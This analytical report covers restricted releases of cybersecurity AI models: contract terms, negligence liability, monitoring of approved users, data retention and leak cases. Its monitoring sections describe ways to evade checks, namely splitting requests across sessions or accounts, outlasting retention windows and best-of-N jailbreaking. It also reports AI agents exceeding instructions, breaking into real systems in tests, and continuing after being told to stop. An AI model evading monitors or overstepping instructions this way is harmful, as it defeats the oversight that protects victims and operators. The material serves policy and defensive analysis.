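OpenAI's setup guide excludes "externally offered security services", customer-facing traffic, and products that pass other people's requests to the model. This seems to conflict with the guide's permission to test systems that customers are "explicitly authorized to assess", which sounds as if it includes a client's network. The addendum allows customers to share or sell access with written consent. A penetration-testing firm should get that consent before it uses Daybreak for a client, even if the client has authorised the test.

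Anthropic has clearer categories. Its ordinary approval for internal work includes bug bounty research an organisation does independently. Each service or product for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic classifies these offerings by how directly the customer can access the model.

- In a managed service, the security firm's staff use the model and review the results. The client receives only the finished work. It never writes a prompt or sees raw output.
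- A constrained product is defensive software that uses the model in the background. Customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and Anthropic must be able to retain the data. It accepts these products only at its lowest tier, Defense Access.
- In an unconstrained product, customers could, for example, prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

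The firm names a security contact and a company officer who approves the application, and it accepts an additional contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Like OpenAI, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, but it ties that right to activity that violates its policies.

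ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes an arrangement close to a constrained product. Hospitals, banks and utilities use Mythos 5 through security tools from Anthropic's partners, such as systems for detecting threats and responding to incidents. A hospital can benefit from the model without having an account that a thief could use to write exploits. But the partner decides what the tool can do, so the hospital can't use the model to investigate a suspicion that the tool wasn't built to handle.

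Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, also contain an indemnity. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over the customer's data or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules, and must pay any resulting judgment or any settlement the customer has approved. The indemnity in OpenAI's addendum covers a wider range of liabilities and costs.

### Why Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms

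A contract can also make a limited release less useful to defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, its agreements kept partners' findings within the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic, included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He gave the example of a large hospital or utility that uses the Mythos model to find a software flaw. Smaller organisations that run similar software need to know about the flaw, but may never get access to the model or be able to afford it.

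Anthropic gave a different account of where the secrecy came from. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for confidentiality. The partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. Both accounts may be true, since a term that partners requested could still stop one of them from warning a supplier.

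In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code. If they follow responsible disclosure norms, they may share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. According to Becker's Hospital Review, health system leaders were hoping to join Glasswing, which then consisted mainly of technology and security companies. Under the new terms, those companies could at least share their findings with hospitals.

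Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, but if a partner finds a flaw in widely used software and can't tell anyone outside the programme, only the partners get one. Secrecy may even leave outsiders worse off, because attackers can study a partner's patch to work out what it fixed. Complete openness would also be dangerous, which is why responsible disclosure normally requires telling the software's maintainers first.

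The new terms permit sharing findings but don't require it. A security company could still keep one to itself so that only its own customers benefit. A developer could prevent this by requiring approved users to report serious flaws to the affected maintainers within a fixed time.

Gottheimer asked OpenAI to allow sharing as well. The August addendum does not ban sharing findings and specifically permits responsible disclosure. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers own the model's output, but neither side may make public statements about their relationship without written permission. A hospital could therefore warn others about a flaw but might need OpenAI's consent to say publicly how it found the flaw.

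### What a contract can't settle

Suppose someone steals a bank employee's login to a restricted model and uses it to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies. The bank's contract determines what the bank owes the developer, but the patient's family never signed it, so its liability cap and private arbitration clause don't bind them. The bank's indemnity only reimburses the developer if the family wins a claim against it, and pays the family nothing directly.

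The family's most likely claim would be for negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. According to Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions and breached it, and that the breach caused a reasonably foreseeable injury. English law has much the same test, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

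A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ordinary negligence is the only liability of this kind that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It is unsettled whether AI models are "products", which would make their developers subject to the special rules for defective goods.

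For limited releases, negligence has an advantage over those rules because it doesn't require a defect. It can cover what Ramakrishnan calls careless entrustment of a dangerous model that works properly, which is similar to lending a car in good condition to someone who is obviously drunk. It can also cover a failure to protect a model from theft.

The duty is much narrower when nobody suffers physical injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan notes that courts allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. The patient's family could probably show that the developer had a duty, but a shop that lost a week's sales in the same attack might have no claim. This limit excludes much of the damage that cyberattacks do. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding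 a customer. That might not help the victims of a human attacker who used the model as a tool.

### Would vetting and monitoring count as reasonable care?

Vetting and monitoring are evidence of care, but a developer can still do them badly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives one test of whether a precaution was necessary, P × L > B, though it notes that scholars dispute the formula. In its usual form, a defendant is negligent if the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L) is greater than the burden of preventing it (B).

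Suppose an extra security check would cost a developer $200,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $50 million attack from 2% to 1%. The check would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses each year, so skipping it would be negligent. If it reduced the chance only to 1.8%, it would prevent an average of $100,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Real developers don't have figures this exact, but the example shows why a court would expect more care for a model that can shut down a hospital than for one that can only review code.

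Following the industry's usual practice helps a developer's defence but doesn't guarantee success. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that professional practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny". *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI developers to tugboat operators, who had a duty to use radio receivers for weather warnings even when this wasn't customary. It argues that developers have a similar duty to act on the safety logs and risk assessments available to them. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore lose a case despite matching the other's screening if both had overlooked a cheap and obvious check.

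A developer that monitors users may have to act on what it learns. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes that courts extend to AI companies the duty many American therapists have to protect people their patients may harm. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his therapists at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Twenty-nine US states now have a mandatory duty to warn or protect.

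Lior sees several difficulties with this idea. Violence is hard to predict, many threatening conversations don't name a victim, and a broad duty could lead companies to spy on millions of users. These objections are weaker for a limited release of a cybersecurity model. The developer has far fewer users to watch and has already checked who they are, and a request to break into a particular hospital identifies the likely victim. But an authorised penetration test of the same hospital could look identical. Reasonable care might therefore mean pausing the work, asking for the hospital's written permission, and calling the police only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

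A record of warnings that nobody acted on would be powerful evidence against a developer. Developers could face this problem when their classifiers label risky requests from approved users without blocking them, as Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview. The labels would show what the company could have known, and a court would ask who read them and what those people did next.

Lior acknowledges that a developer might decide it is safer not to monitor at all, but thinks courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance as a defense when there is clear evidence that serious harm can happen. For a restricted model, the developer's reason for restricting it would provide some of that evidence.

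### Does calling a model dangerous increase the risk of liability?

Anthropic publicly warned about Mythos Preview, so it would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen a cyberattack. *Operational Agency* notes that American courts already accept internal safety reports as evidence of what a manufacturer knew. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may also present a company's publicly stated policies as a standard of care that it set for itself and failed to meet.

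A developer could answer that it foresaw misuse in general but not this particular attack. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses earlier work by Lior, who argues that a general risk can be enough to make harm foreseeable. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty, but argues that it leaves open the harder problem of how to divide the blame among several people and an AI system.

A developer can foresee harm without being negligent, however. Anthropic's warning shows that it knew about the danger, but also explains why it took the precaution of limiting access. A developer would be in the weakest position if it called its model dangerous, turned off the safeguards for an applicant it had barely checked, and then ignored signs of misuse. One that acted on its own warning would have a much better defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further and argues that thorough documentation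 reduces the liability of responsible developers.

Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about developers' incentives. He argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. He thinks no change to liability rules would fully solve this, so he wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers look for risks before anyone is hurt. This seems right, since a developer that is good at finding dangers shouldn't be worse off in court than one that never looked. Laws that require large developers to publish risk assessments already limit how much those developers can hide, though they can redact sensitive parts.

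### Who caused the harm?

Even a careless developer can win if its carelessness didn't cause the injury. If the hospital's attacker could have done the same damage with a public model, the developer can argue that better screening would have changed nothing. That argument is harder for a company to make if it has advertised its restricted model as far more capable than any public one.

The developer can also argue that the attacker's act broke the chain of causation, a defence called *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act"). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model. The defence is weaker for a limited release, because an approved user may not need a jailbreak when the developer has turned off the relevant safeguards. American courts also often reject the defence when the crime was the danger that the defendant should have guarded against.

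Blaming the model is unlikely to work either. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has considered how existing law applies to AI. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* concludes from the taskforce's analysis that judges are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer.

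In the hospital case, the thief would be the most to blame but might never be found or have any money. The family could sue the developer, and also the bank for failing to protect the login. If the developer had to pay, it could seek repayment from the bank under an indemnity like OpenAI's. The bank might reply that it shouldn't have to pay for the developer's own carelessness. American courts often require clear wording before making a customer do that, and OpenAI's indemnity doesn't mention OpenAI's own negligence.

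### What the courts have decided so far

No court is known to have ruled on whether a developer is liable to an outsider when an approved user misuses a restricted model. Lior wrote in April 2026 that courts had not yet worked out which liability rules apply when AI causes harm. Arbitration will probably keep many disputes between developers and their business customers out of court, so the first useful ruling is more likely to come from an injured outsider's lawsuit.

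The closest cases involve public chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim against a chatbot company. The ruling didn't establish that the company was liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot encouraged a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. This is closer to the hospital case because the victim was not the user, but the plaintiff blames the chatbot's own behaviour.

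*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, could show what courts expect of a company that receives warnings about a user. A father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior also discusses a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account eight months earlier but decided that her conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. Closing an account may not be enough if the developer has reason to think the user will hurt someone by other means.

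*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability rather than negligence for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, so a developer would pay however careful it had been. Liability would be capped, and victims could claim only from the developer. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could make developers too reluctant to offer useful capabilities, since they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. That concern applies strongly to tools that help hospitals and banks defend themselves. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness using records that the developer holds. But unless the law also banned indemnities, a developer could still recover the money from its customer through a clause like OpenAI's.

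## How are approved users monitored?

When Anthropic gave its first partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its classifiers watched their cybersecurity requests but didn't block any. The classifiers were probes, small programs that read a model's internal signals while it works. Anthropic had them look for three categories of request:

- Prohibited use covers requests that very rarely have a harmless purpose, such as developing a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine).
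- High-risk dual use covers requests that some defenders make but that could do significant harm in an attack, such as developing an exploit.
- Dual use covers requests that are often harmless but could help an attacker, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic chose not to block because the release was small and the partners were vetted defenders, who often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

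This reasoning is sound for exploits but weaker for worms. If harmless requests in the prohibited category are so rare, blocking that category would have hindered the partners very little, and Anthropic could have made exceptions for the few people who study worms. Anthropic's later access tiers keep some blocks.

Without blocking, the developer depends on detecting misuse and responding quickly. Suppose a thief logs in at 11 p.m. with a bank employee's password and has a working exploit by midnight. If a reviewer sees the flag at nine the next morning, the thief has had nine hours to use the exploit, and closing the account only prevents the thief from making another.

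A reviewer also needs more than the category to judge a flag. A penetration tester may trigger the high-risk category all day because writing exploits is part of the job. The reviewer needs to know which systems the customer is allowed to test and when and where its staff usually work. A request for an exploit is ordinary when a bank's red team is testing the bank's own software, but a request from the same account is alarming if it comes from a new country and targets a hospital.

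Anthropic's main safety policy doesn't specify how much of this monitoring a model needs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, notes that offensive hacking isn't one of the policy's four threat models and has no formal threshold. It adds that hacking nevertheless drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, including changes to monitoring and data retention. Anthropic could therefore presumably relax its cybersecurity monitoring without violating that policy.

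### From request to suspension

Anthropic has documented the early steps of its monitoring much better than the later ones. The table covers its default arrangement for Mythos 5 and later models.

| Step | What is documented | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Anthropic requires 30 days of retention on every platform | How long it kept records for Mythos Preview before this rule |
| Automated flag | Software checks for harmful content | The exact criteria |
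| Comparison across sessions and accounts | Software looks for patterns across many requests | Which patterns count, and how it links accounts |
| Human review | A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations | How quickly they look, and how many flags they read |
| Contact with the customer | The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information | When Anthropic gets in touch, and how long the customer has to answer |
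| Suspension | The contract allows it | How much evidence Anthropic needs, and how often it suspends approved users |

The logging rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to "covered models", meaning those Anthropic considers enough of an advance to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Fable models. Mythos Preview isn't on the list, although partners had used it for two months before the rule began.

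By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

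The exception for flagged data lets Anthropic keep that data for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article critical of both companies. If an approved red team triggers the classifiers every day, Anthropic might keep much of the team's most sensitive work well beyond 30 days.

Contact with the customer is less well documented. An archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers to help verify their identity and how they use the service. This lets Anthropic ask a penetration tester for the hospital's written permission, but a reasonable request for information has no fixed deadline for a reply. Anthropic hasn't published a rule on whether it suspends the account before or after it asks, which is important in an attack that takes an hour.

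### Misuse in harmless-looking parts

Suppose an attacker wants to break into a hospital's network. Over two weeks, they ask a model to explain how a remote-access product checks passwords, write a script that reads a server's version number, find flaws in an old release of the product, and fix a program that copies files overnight. A network administrator might ask for any of these, so a classifier that looks at one request at a time is unlikely to flag them, even though together they look like preparation for a break-in. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI similarly describes requests that each look like ordinary research until someone reads them together. An attacker can also divide the requests among several accounts so that no account contains the whole plan.

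Repetition can also defeat checks that look at one request at a time. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Software that compares the attempts can detect hundreds of nearly identical prompts. This matters even in a limited release that doesn't block hacking requests, because the release may still block other requests. Mythos Preview, for example, still blocked help with biological weapons.

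*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack on about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen logins between sessions. Anthropic documented the case in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The misuse cases in that report are good evidence that attackers spread their work across sessions, but they involve Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they are not evidence about how approved Mythos users behave.

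Comparing requests can also reveal when a model exceeds its user's instructions. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a flaw to get into an internal database without permission. OpenAI mentions an agent that continues after being told to stop. In these cases the approved user may be the victim, and warning them and stopping the agent may be more useful than suspending their account.

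How long a developer keeps data limits what it can find. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". Thirty days of data is ample for that, but an attacker who waits five weeks between steps could escape detection because the record of each step would be deleted before the next. An attacker who splits the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could also escape. Keeping data for longer would help only with the first problem, and would expose more of honest customers' work.

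### The dispute over 30-day retention

Before June, some business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer's software checks prompts and answers and then discards them. Anthropic's new rule overrode this arrangement for the covered models, so these customers had to allow retention or keep using older models.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were among the many organizations unable to adopt the new models, because the requirement conflicted with privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

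Anthropic found that the rule also caused practical problems for customers. When a company adds a supplier that holds sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some companies must also follow rules on who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic may not be allowed to see them.

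Keeping data at all also creates a legal risk. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. A promise not to train on data gives no protection against such an order, but OpenAI said customers with zero data retention weren't affected because it had never kept their data.

Anthropic replied that it wanted the data for safety and had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. It admitted in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also recognised that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't do the same.

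Anthropic had a good argument for comparing requests over time, but someone other than Anthropic could keep the data this requires, and both companies used this in their next proposals.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that detecting some risks requires context over time. But OpenAI proposed to get that context without letting its staff read customers' conversations.

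OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes monitoring in which the customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the data on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems compare related interactions. When they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity.

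OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records, and can share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or show that the work was legitimate. The one exception to the promise of zero retention is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for people to review, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

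OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start the wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The preview was for eligible business customers in general, with no separate arrangement for Daybreak.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Douglas confirmed that Anthropic was working on a similar system. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider globally systemically important. Anthropic opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November.

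Under EFS, customers can separately choose to store their conversations in their own cloud account, encrypt them with their own keys, and have review fully automated so that no Anthropic employee reads them. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. When it finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers. (Developers also use "safety case" in an unrelated sense, for an argument that a model is safe to release.) The customer's security team can load the alert into the system it already uses for security warnings. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then reviews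 the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

While customers wait for EFS, Anthropic offers some of them a temporary exemption from retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic names only Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as covered, although CX Today's headline suggests that Mythos is too. Excluding Mythos makes sense, since its approved users have fewer blocks and Anthropic relies more on records to catch misuse. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on exempt customers' traffic and may withdraw the exemption.

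The table compares the four arrangements and assumes that an EFS customer has chosen all three options.

| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Temporary exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some services | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account | Nobody |
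| Who holds the keys | The company storing the data, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer | There is no stored data to encrypt |
| Who sees a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers, who can read the conversation | The customer sees the full alert, and OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer | Anthropic's real-time systems |
| Who must act | Anthropic | OpenAI decides on enforcement, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer investigates and reports back | Anthropic |

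Customer-held keys give less privacy than they may seem to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, wherever they are. Keeping the keys from the developer's staff protects customers from curious employees, but customers still have to trust the developer's software. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design or explained in detail how the scanning worked.

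Splitting up the data may also make some attacks harder to find. Suppose a thief steals logins from three companies and uses each for part of an attack. If Anthropic holds all three sets of conversations, it can compare them directly. Under EFS, they are stored in three companies' accounts and encrypted with separate keys. Anthropic might still be able to compare the alerts, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether it does, and each company's part of the attack may be too small to trigger an alert.

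### Can customers investigate themselves?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) leaves most of the investigating to customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". How well this works depends on who is misusing the model.

If an outsider has stolen a login, the customer is probably best placed to investigate. If someone is using a bank employee's account to write exploits, for example, the bank can find out within minutes that the employee is on a plane. Anthropic would have to ask the bank. The bank also has a strong reason to act, since the thief may have access to its other systems too.

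Misuse by an employee is harder to handle. The employer can interview the person and check what they were supposed to be working on, but it may prefer to deal with the matter quietly. If it reports the misuse, it could lose its access, be embarrassed in front of clients and, under terms like those of OpenAI's addendum, face unlimited liability. A manager might therefore accept a weak explanation from a valued tester.

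Self-investigation fails when the person who receives the alert is the one misusing the model, such as a dishonest head of security or the owner of a front company that passed the screening. The alert then warns the attacker, who can change methods or try to delete the records from storage that the customer controls. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained how it would notice missing records, or what happens if a customer investigates badly or reports nothing.

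OpenAI's design works better against a front company because OpenAI gets its own signal, so the company can't stop it from learning that something serious happened. But OpenAI can learn little about an approved red team from an alert's category and severity, because the team's permitted work includes writing exploits and bypassing logins. OpenAI may have to ask the customer for details, and then it depends on the customer's honesty again.

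A developer could fix much of this without reading every flagged conversation. It should receive a minimal copy of each alert and suspend the customer's access if the customer doesn't answer by a set deadline. Alerts should also go to a second contact outside the security team, such as the company's internal auditor. For the most serious alerts, an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the relevant conversations. Customers would lose some privacy in those cases, but this seems a fair condition for using a model that isn't available to the public.

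Customers also need enough staff to review alerts. Suppose a bank's staff have 200,000 conversations with a model each month and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, producing 200 false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 100 hours a month, well over half of one analyst's time. A large bank can easily spare that time, but a hospital with two security staff probably can't. The hospital's staff may start closing alerts without reading them carefully and miss a real attack because it looks much like the earlier false alarms.

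Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* already advises business customers to set up their own human review and to restrict or remove users who often break the rules. This advice mainly suits businesses whose own customers use the product. In a limited release, the people breaking the rules may be the business customer's own security staff, who would normally do the reviewing.

### Access through cloud companies

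A developer can share the job of monitoring with a cloud company. Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to its covered models wherever it offers them, but the data goes to different places:

- When customers use Anthropic's own platform, directly or through its version on Amazon Web Services, Anthropic handles the retained data.
- On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's separate service for running AI models, the data stays with Amazon. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, it stays with Google.
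- On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for each Azure subscription. Those with zero data retention need a separate subscription to use the covered models.

EFS divides responsibilities the same way. Pogorelec reports that for Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

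Access through a cloud provider suits customers that already trust Amazon or Google with their data, since they don't have to add another company. But it complicates the response to a security incident. Amazon may be the first to detect a stolen login, while Anthropic approved the customer and knows what work it said it would do. Someone has to put that information together quickly, even at night. If an attacker uses Bedrock through one customer and Anthropic's platform through another, the evidence is also split between Amazon and Anthropic.

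A developer that releases a restricted model through cloud companies should agree with each of them in advance on what counts as a serious alert, who can suspend an account, and how soon they must tell each other. Anthropic and its cloud partners may have such agreements, but they haven't published the details.

### No published detection rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much misuse by approved users its monitoring catches, or how often it flags legitimate work. The cybersecurity chapter of Mythos Preview's system card describes the three categories but gives no detection or error rates for them.

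The companies publish some related numbers. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's transparency page lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material found by matching files against known images, and 2,018 found by a classifier that looks for new material. These figures don't measure how much the systems miss, and they concern a different kind of misuse.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users of the public Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before. The drop suggests that the earlier safeguards interrupted a lot of honest work, but the figure doesn't separate correct interventions from mistaken ones, so it isn't an error rate.

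One known case shows that a developer can monitor its customers and still miss misuse elsewhere. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route had stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic had also overlooked the contractors' platforms in its February risk report, and later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. The contractors weren't Glasswing partners, so the case doesn't measure how well Anthropic monitored those partners.

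Developers could test how well their monitoring detects misuse by staging attacks. With the agreement of a few customers, a trusted team could use approved accounts to imitate a thief, a dishonest employee and an attacker who splits the work into small parts. If the monitoring caught 90 of 100 staged attacks, the true detection rate for such attacks would probably be between about 83% and 94%. The developer should also measure the time from the first harmful request to suspension, since catching an attack a week late may be little better than missing it.

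Publishing the overall rate of attacks that escaped monitoring and the typical response time would give away very little, although the details of those attacks would help criminals. Customers could then judge what they get in return for their loss of privacy, and the public could judge whether monitoring is good enough to replace blocking.

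## What is known about leaks and misuse by people with access?

In the best-documented breach of a limited release in 2026, a small unauthorized group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model. No public report has confirmed that an approved user attacked anyone with a restricted cybersecurity model, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown how much such misuse it would detect.

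### Four kinds of case

Some insiders mean harm. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding didn't take a model, but his case shows why such people are hard to catch, because his job gave him a reason to open the files.

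Others are careless or curious. They lend a login to a friend, leave a key in published code, or try a model they don't need for work. Carelessness can cause serious harm even when everyone involved is authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The evaluation partner that built all four tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the released versions.

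Someone who is honest when the developer screens them may later give in to a bribe or a threat. No public case involves a restricted AI model, but this has happened at other technology companies. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to copy customers' personal data. The workers had authorised access to the data, and the theft affected about 70,000 customers.

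An outsider can use an insider's account without the insider's knowledge. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's systems, data or staff.

One incident can involve both insiders and outsiders. When a curious employee shares a login, outsiders can use the employee's account, and the developer may know nothing about them or what they want.

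### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

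One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group found the model using that person's access, along with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The group did not have to break into Anthropic's own systems.

The forum's members collect information about unreleased AI models and reportedly described themselves as curious. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. They avoided hacking, reportedly because they didn't want Anthropic to notice them.

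Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were looking for cybersecurity requests, so they did not pick up a stranger who asked only for websites. People with worse intentions could have spent two weeks learning how the model behaved through similar harmless requests, then asked for exploits on the last day. Checks on who was using the account, and from where, would have been more likely to catch the group early.

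Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

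Anthropic's risk report of 14 August describes how data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview could be reached this way for about two weeks. Nobody took model weights, reached customers' data or breached Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

The incident in the August account is probably the one Bloomberg reported. Both involve contractors who evaluated or labelled data for Anthropic, both came to light in April, and the two weeks match the time between the launch and Bloomberg's story. But the August account mentions a few contractors and a stolen key, while Bloomberg described one contractor and a group of forum members. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) connects the two.

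If they are the same, Anthropic took only 90 minutes to contain the access, but it had already lasted about 14 days, and Anthropic found out only because an outsider told it. The strangers may also have used the model with fewer safeguards than the Glasswing partners did. The model that the contractors reached ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, which Anthropic had kept on for the partners unless it exempted them.

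Anthropic reviewed the logs and concluded that the risk was low. thezvi agrees that biological misuse was unlikely but worries more about distillation (training another model on Mythos Preview's answers). Distillation takes many answers, so the logs should show whether it was possible.

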